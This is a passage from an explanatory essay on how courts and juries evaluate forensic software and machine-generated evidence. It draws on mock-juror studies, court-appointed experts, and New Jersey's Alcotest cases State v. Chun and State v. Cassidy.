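An experiment from the same period gives some reason to think that the problem was more than vocabulary. In *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science*, Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) asked 144 Florida judges whether they would admit an expert's study. Some read about a sound study and others about a version with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws made no significant difference to their decisions. The case concerned sexual harassment, but a validation study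 of software can have similar faults. A judge who would not notice a missing control group might also fail to notice that the right person was always in the database in a face-recognition test.

### Mock jurors, error rates and cross-examination

Once a judge admits a result, jurors have to decide how much weight to give it. Researchers study this by giving volunteers a summary of an invented trial, changing one part of the evidence, and comparing the verdicts.

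In *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, William Thompson and Eryn Newman (2015) tested three ways of presenting a forensic match to 541 people recruited online. An expert gave the chance of a coincidental match, a likelihood ratio, or words that stood for a likelihood ratio. With DNA evidence, stronger evidence led to more convictions in all three formats. With shoeprints, verdicts followed the strength of the evidence only when the expert gave the chance of a coincidental match. Many participants also misinterpreted the statistics, and some committed the prosecutor's fallacy.

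Telling jurors how often a method fails can change their verdicts, but the effect depends on what they already believe about the method. In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence* (2020), Brandon Garrett, William Crozier and Rebecca Grady gave 897 online participants written testimony about either a fingerprint or a voice comparison. Error rates reduced guilty votes in the fingerprint case but not in the voice case, where participants were already more sceptical. An error rate may therefore matter most for familiar evidence that jurors would otherwise regard as nearly infallible. Jurors may see DNA software that way because people already trust DNA, but the experiment did not test software.

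Cross-examination can also make jurors more skeptical of forensic evidence. Thompson and Nicholas Scurich (2019), in *How Cross-Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations of Forensic Science Evidence*, recruited jurors at a county courthouse and gave them a case that relied on a bite-mark expert. The jurors found the expert less credible and were less likely to convict if he admitted under questioning that his conclusion was subjective, or that he had known facts about the case that might have biased him.

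Questions about bias may help a defendant less when the evidence comes from software. An expert who relies on a program can truthfully answer that it doesn't use the suspect's confession and applies the same procedure to every sample. Jurors might take this as a sign of accuracy, although it removes only one source of error. A better cross-examination would focus on the human choices around the program. For example, a lawyer could ask who estimated the number of contributors to a DNA mixture and whether that person had already seen the suspect's profile.

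These mock-trial results have other limits. Online participants read for a few minutes, do not deliberate, and know that nobody will go to prison. Participants in these studies also heard from human experts, so the results may not apply to a printout or to testimony from an officer who only operated the machine. And a lower conviction rate does not necessarily mean that jurors reasoned better. An error rate should reduce convictions much more when the match is nearly the whole case than when other strong evidence supports it. To test whether jurors make that distinction, an experiment has to vary both the quality of the tool and the strength of the other evidence. Otherwise, jurors who have learned to tell good software from bad may give the same verdicts as jurors who have become suspicious of all software.

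## How a court can get an independent check

A judge normally sees only the evidence the parties bring. If a defendant can't pay for an expert, a DNA result may reach the jury unchallenged, and few judges could test the software behind it themselves. Courts and governments have several ways to get an independent check.

| Source of the check | What it can find | Who pays | Effect on neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
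| Defence expert at public expense | A fault in this sample, this run or this analyst's choices | The public, case by case | Partisan, but balances the prosecution's expert |
| Court-appointed expert | The same faults, including ones neither party raised | The public in federal criminal cases, usually the parties in civil ones | Works for neither side, though jurors may defer too much |
| Special master | Faults in a tool that affects many cases | The court, with the parties paying their own experts | Neutral, but depends heavily on what the parties raise |
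| Testing body | How often a tool errs on known samples | Taxpayers or developers | Independent of the case, less so if developers pay |
| Forensic regulator | Missing procedures, poor training, unreported changes | Mostly taxpayers | Independent of the case, but may grow close to the laboratories |
| Shared test set | Differences between tools on the same samples | Whoever builds it, once | Fair to all tools if developers can't see the answers |
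| Research licence | Faults that outside researchers think to look for | Researchers | Good, unless the developer controls what they publish |

### Experts for the defence and for the court

A defence expert is usually best placed to find a fault in a particular result, because they can examine the sample, the settings and the analyst's notes. In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give a poor defendant access to a psychiatrist if his sanity will be a significant issue at trial. Many lower courts have extended this to other experts, but defendants generally have to show a specific need. A lawyer who doesn't know what might be wrong with a program may need an expert's help to show that need.

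Some lawyers don't ask for the money that is available. An Alabama jury convicted Anthony Ray Hinton of two murders after the prosecution's experts matched bullets to his mother's revolver. His lawyer wrongly believed that the state would pay no more than $1,000 for an expert, so he hired one he knew was inadequate. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that this mistake made the lawyer's work deficient. New tests failed to link the bullets to the gun, and prosecutors dropped the case the next year, after Hinton had spent nearly thirty years in prison.

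Federal judges can appoint their own expert under Rule 706, whether or not a party asks. The expert must report any findings to both sides, and either side can call the expert as a witness and cross-examine them. Judges rarely use this power. In a survey that the Federal Judicial Center published in 1993, only about a fifth of federal trial judges had ever appointed an expert, and around half of those had done it only once.

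A neutral expert can be hard to find, because someone who knows probabilistic genotyping well enough to compare STRmix with TrueAllele may already have taken a side. Jurors may also treat the expert's opinion as settled if they learn that the judge chose the expert. The judge can avoid this by not telling them, or by using the expert only to help decide whether to admit the evidence.

A court can appoint a special master, often a retired judge, to hear evidence and recommend findings. Special masters need not be scientists. New Jersey has twice appointed one to examine the same breath tester, the Alcotest 7110.

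### *State v. Chun*

Twenty drivers charged in Middlesex County challenged the reliability of the Alcotest breath machine. Hoens (2008), in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al*, describes how the New Jersey Supreme Court took over their cases in December 2005 and appointed Michael Patrick King, a retired appeals judge, as special master. The court had raised the possibility of independent experts. According to a repost of his report, *Alcotest breath machine* (2008), King consulted the parties and decided that he did not need an independent expert to prove the facts, especially because the proceedings were quasi-criminal. Over four months he heard eleven witnesses for the state and two experts for the defence.

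Draeger, which makes the Alcotest, was not a party and refused to disclose its source code. King therefore relied on tests of samples with known alcohol levels, and in February 2007 he found the device generally reliable. Draeger then joined the case, and the court sent it back to King for a review of the code.

In *State v. Chun*, the New Jersey Supreme Court wanted Draeger and the defendants to jointly choose one independent software company to review the code. Its order gave the company 90 days from receiving the code, and King another 14 days to report. But the two sides could not agree on a company, and King said he was not well equipped to choose one, so the court let each side hire its own. The two companies reached different conclusions, so King heard ten more days of testimony. The review became another contest between the parties' experts and took just over six months.

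The review found one bug that could produce a wrong result, which Draeger's own expert identified. The Alcotest measures each breath twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell. It reports the lowest acceptable reading and drops the third decimal place. If the readings from the first two breaths are too far apart, it requires a third breath, which makes six readings, but the program set aside memory for only four, so it could leave out the fuel-cell reading from the second breath. If that reading was 0.079 and the next lowest was 0.081, the device would report 0.08, enough for a conviction, instead of 0.07. Ordinary tests with known samples would probably have missed this, because identical samples rarely give readings far enough apart to trigger a third test.

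Both software companies also missed that Draeger's software adjusts for the ageing of the fuel cell. King summoned Brian Shaffer, the Draeger programmer responsible for the code, who revealed this near the end of his testimony. When the software detects ageing, it raises the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the difference between that reading and the infrared one. For example, if the infrared reading is 0.084 and the fuel-cell reading is 0.080, it can raise the fuel-cell reading to 0.081. Draeger had claimed that the two measurements were completely independent.

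The court accepted the adjustment because old fuel cells read too low. It was also confident that the review had revealed the software's errors. It pointed out that the Alcotest measured known samples correctly and that the fuel-cell reading was sometimes the higher of the two. These results are good evidence that the software was not forcing the readings to match, but weaker evidence that nothing else was hidden, since two teams had read the code without noticing the adjustment.

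The court allowed prosecutors to use Alcotest results under conditions that included the following:

- The readings from two breaths had to be within 0.005 of their average, or within 5% if that was more. The state had doubled this range on its own initiative.
- Prosecutors had to recalculate every result that involved a third breath.
- Draeger had to fix the bug, restore a disabled feature that shut the device down after a catastrophic error, and print the software version on every report.
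- The state had to recalibrate each device every six months instead of every year, and give specific public notice of software changes.
- Draeger had to offer defence lawyers and their experts training at a reasonable cost.
- Prosecutors had to disclose twelve documents about the device's upkeep and put the most important ones in evidence, including the latest calibration report.

The parties also asked the court to appoint an independent software company to review future versions. It declined to do so at that stage.

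### *State v. Cassidy*

The next major problem was in the calibration, not the software. A state police coordinator calibrated each Alcotest with vapour from heated solutions of known strength. The solutions had to be within 0.2 degrees of 34°C, roughly the temperature of human breath, and the coordinator had to confirm this with a thermometer traceable to NIST's standards.

Prosecutors alleged that one coordinator, Marc Dennis, skipped the thermometer check on three instruments in October 2015 and falsely certified that he had done it. Dennis had calibrated instruments in five counties over seven years. According to *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (Timpone, 2018), 20,667 people had given breath samples on machines he calibrated. Eileen Cassidy had pleaded guilty solely because of a result from one of those machines, eleven days before prosecutors charged Dennis.

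The state asked the New Jersey Supreme Court to decide whether the missing step mattered, and argued that it did not. The court appointed another retired appeals judge, Joseph Lisa, as special master. He watched a trooper demonstrate a calibration, heard five expert witnesses and wrote a 198-page report.

Temperature matters because a cooler solution gives off less alcohol. If the solution is colder than the coordinator thinks, calibration sets the instrument to treat weak vapour as strong, and it then reads drivers' breath too high. The defence expert, Andreas Stolz, testified that an undetected error of one degree would change the readings by 7%. The court gave the example of a device reading a true level of 0.075 as 0.082. That is an error of about 9%, but even a 7% error would raise the reading to 0.080.

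The state argued that two other temperature probes made the thermometer redundant, but Draeger had made and calibrated both. If its laboratory had used the wrong temperature for all its equipment, the probes' readings would have matched and not revealed the mistake. Thomas Brettell, the scientist who designed the procedure, said he had included the thermometer for this reason. The state also claimed that ten things would have to go wrong at once to affect a result, but Lisa found that three fairly minor errors would be enough.

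The court ruled that results from machines calibrated without the thermometer were inadmissible. The state had to prove that the method was reliable without the missing step, and it failed to do so. The court did not find that any of the 20,667 results was wrong. Cassidy had died by then, and the court vacated her conviction.

A source code review in 2007 could not have caught a coordinator skipping a calibration step in 2015. But the first inquiry had barely examined the calibration procedure. Witnesses described the procedure to King, the defendants did not dispute it, and nobody put a written version in the record. The court then relied on calibration documents to prove that each device was in good working order, so a coordinator who falsely certified his own work could satisfy the court's main safeguard.

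In 2008 the court had also ordered a software change that would print the thermometer's serial number on calibration reports. Nobody made the change, and in 2013 the court excused the state from it. Coordinators wrote the number by hand. Even a printed number would not have proved that anyone had put the thermometer in the solution. In *Cassidy*, the court recommended that coordinators write down the temperature readings. A dishonest coordinator could invent those too, but an auditor could at least check them for suspicious patterns.

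Michigan discovered a similar problem much sooner. According to the State of Michigan's *Technician Sentenced for Falsifying Records of Breathalyzer Instruments* (2020), a contractor's technician falsified three certifications for one county's breath tester in November and December 2019. He produced one on a spare instrument at his home and the other two by cutting and pasting. State police noticed discrepancies during a routine technical review on 2 January 2020, less than a week after the last false certificate, and temporarily took all their instruments out of service. The same review might not have caught Dennis, because a skipped thermometer check leaves fewer traces than a forged report. Even so, regular reviews of maintenance records cost much less than reopening thousands of convictions.

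New Jersey took about a year to notify the people affected. In February 2025, News 12's *20,000 drunk driving convictions in question due to faulty breathalyzer tests* (2025) reported that about 20,000 people convicted between 2008 and 2016 might still be able to seek relief. It also said Dennis had gone to prison for tampering with the breath testers, but the New Jersey Attorney General's Office (2023) had announced that he was sentenced for misusing a police identification card to get out of traffic stops. An unreliable conviction can also affect later punishment. In the New Jersey Courts' *State of New Jersey vs. Thomas Zin*, an appeals court vacated a drunk driver's sentence because of *Cassidy* and ordered the trial court to resentence him as a first offender.

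### Checks that don't wait for a lawsuit

A testing body that ran the Alcotest on known samples could have measured its accuracy before twenty drivers challenged it. The testing body might also have found the memory bug if it had made the first two breath samples disagree. It would not have caught Dennis, because it would have tested a properly calibrated machine. An inspector who watched calibrations unannounced, or compared different coordinators' records, would have had a better chance of catching him.

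England and Wales have a Forensic Science Regulator, whose statutory code took effect in October 2023. The regulator can investigate forensic work and order an organisation to correct it. A court may take a breach of the code into account, but a breach does not automatically make the evidence inadmissible. A regulator can miss changes that nobody reports to it.

A shared test set lets a court compare programs on the same samples. NIST tests face recognition programs this way, using photographs that it keeps from developers. If the answers are public, as with Boston University's DNA profiles, a developer can keep adjusting a program until it does well on those samples without making it more accurate on others. Public sets still help defence experts and researchers who could not afford to make hundreds of DNA mixtures.

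Researchers with a licence to use a tool can look for faults without waiting for a defendant to hire them. They can also publish any faults they find, whereas a protective order may prevent a defence expert from discussing them outside the case. But researchers usually can't see the evidence in a particular case, so they can't tell whether a fault changed the tool's result.

In the United States, the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act would have created a national testing programme for forensic software. Representative Mark Takano of California introduced versions in 2019, 2021 and 2024, but none became law, and the last lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The 2024 bill would have had NIST set standards and test the software, required federal investigators to use tested programs, and stopped developers from using trade secrets to withhold evidence from defendants. Most American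 prosecutions take place in state courts, so the bill's direct effect would have been limited, but state defendants could also have used the published test results.

Judges have also received more guidance on what to ask. In 2025 the National Center for State Courts, which advises state judges, issued short reference cards on AI evidence, including one for material that a party admits came from AI and one for suspected fakes. The fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies prepare for judges, appeared at the end of 2025 with a new guide to artificial intelligence. Such guidance can help a judge notice that a party has offered no error rate. To find out whether an offered rate is right, the judge still needs someone who can examine the tool or its test results.

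### After the judge admits the evidence

Once a judge admits a machine's output, the opponent can still try to persuade the jury that it is wrong, though this is harder without an expert to cross-examine. The draft committee note to Rule 707 that Furman circulated in May 2026 suggests that the opponent might offer reports, data and expert testimony against the output. A contrary report will be most useful if it covers the same version of the tool and samples like the one in the case.

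The note also suggests that the opponent could show that the tool has produced inconsistent results. It compares this to Rule 806, which lets a lawyer challenge the credibility of someone whose hearsay statement the jury has heard, for example by proving that the person once said something different. Not every inconsistency matters. Suppose the defence runs a DNA program ten times on the same data. If the likelihood ratios range from 900,000 to 1.1 million, the variation hardly affects the case. If they range from 3 to 1 million, the reported figure depended largely on chance. The opponent can show such inconsistency only with access to the program or a record of its earlier runs.

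Finally, the note says judges should consider a limiting instruction. The judge would tell jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong, and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. This takes almost no effort, and judges can do it without a new rule. But jurors would hear the same warning about a well-tested breathalyzer and an untested chatbot, so it would not help them tell good evidence from bad, and might make them distrust both.

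A more specific instruction, such as a reminder that the reported likelihood ratio does not account for laboratory mistakes, would be more useful to jurors. Many American states restrict judges' comments on the evidence, so the parties may have to agree on the wording or present the point through a witness.

### Delay, cost and the judge's role

Independent checks can cause long delays. *Chun* was decided 27 months after New Jersey's supreme court took over the cases, and in the meantime the court put most first offenders' sentences on hold. But the decision settled the main questions about a device that police used in 17 of the state's 21 counties. Without a joint hearing, lawyers could have disputed the same software in every drunk-driving case. Courts can limit the delay by letting other cases continue, as New Jersey did for repeat offenders and for drivers who had not taken an Alcotest.

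Expert reviews may also favour whichever side has more money. In *Chun*, the defendants had to pay for their own software company, which a single driver facing a fine would be unlikely to do. This is a good reason to fund such reviews publicly and let later defendants use the results. In most civil cases, a judge who appoints an expert under Rule 706 can order the richer party to pay more of the fee. Routine testing helps poor defendants even more because they benefit without having to ask for it.

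The most serious objection is that a judge who looks for evidence becomes an investigator. In a criminal case, a court's expert might find proof that the prosecution had failed to provide. King may have had this in mind when he cited the quasi-criminal nature of the proceedings as a reason not to appoint an expert. But a judge can investigate openly, which is very different from privately asking a chatbot about the facts. French and German courts routinely appoint experts, and Shaffer revealed the fuel-cell adjustment in a hearing where both sides could question him.

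A judge can also leave the investigation to the party that has to prove the machine was reliable. If a prosecutor can't produce an error log or test results, the judge can count that against the evidence. King concluded that he could do this when Draeger withheld its code, but he still found the device reliable. This approach will work only if developers and prosecutors believe the judge is willing to exclude the result.
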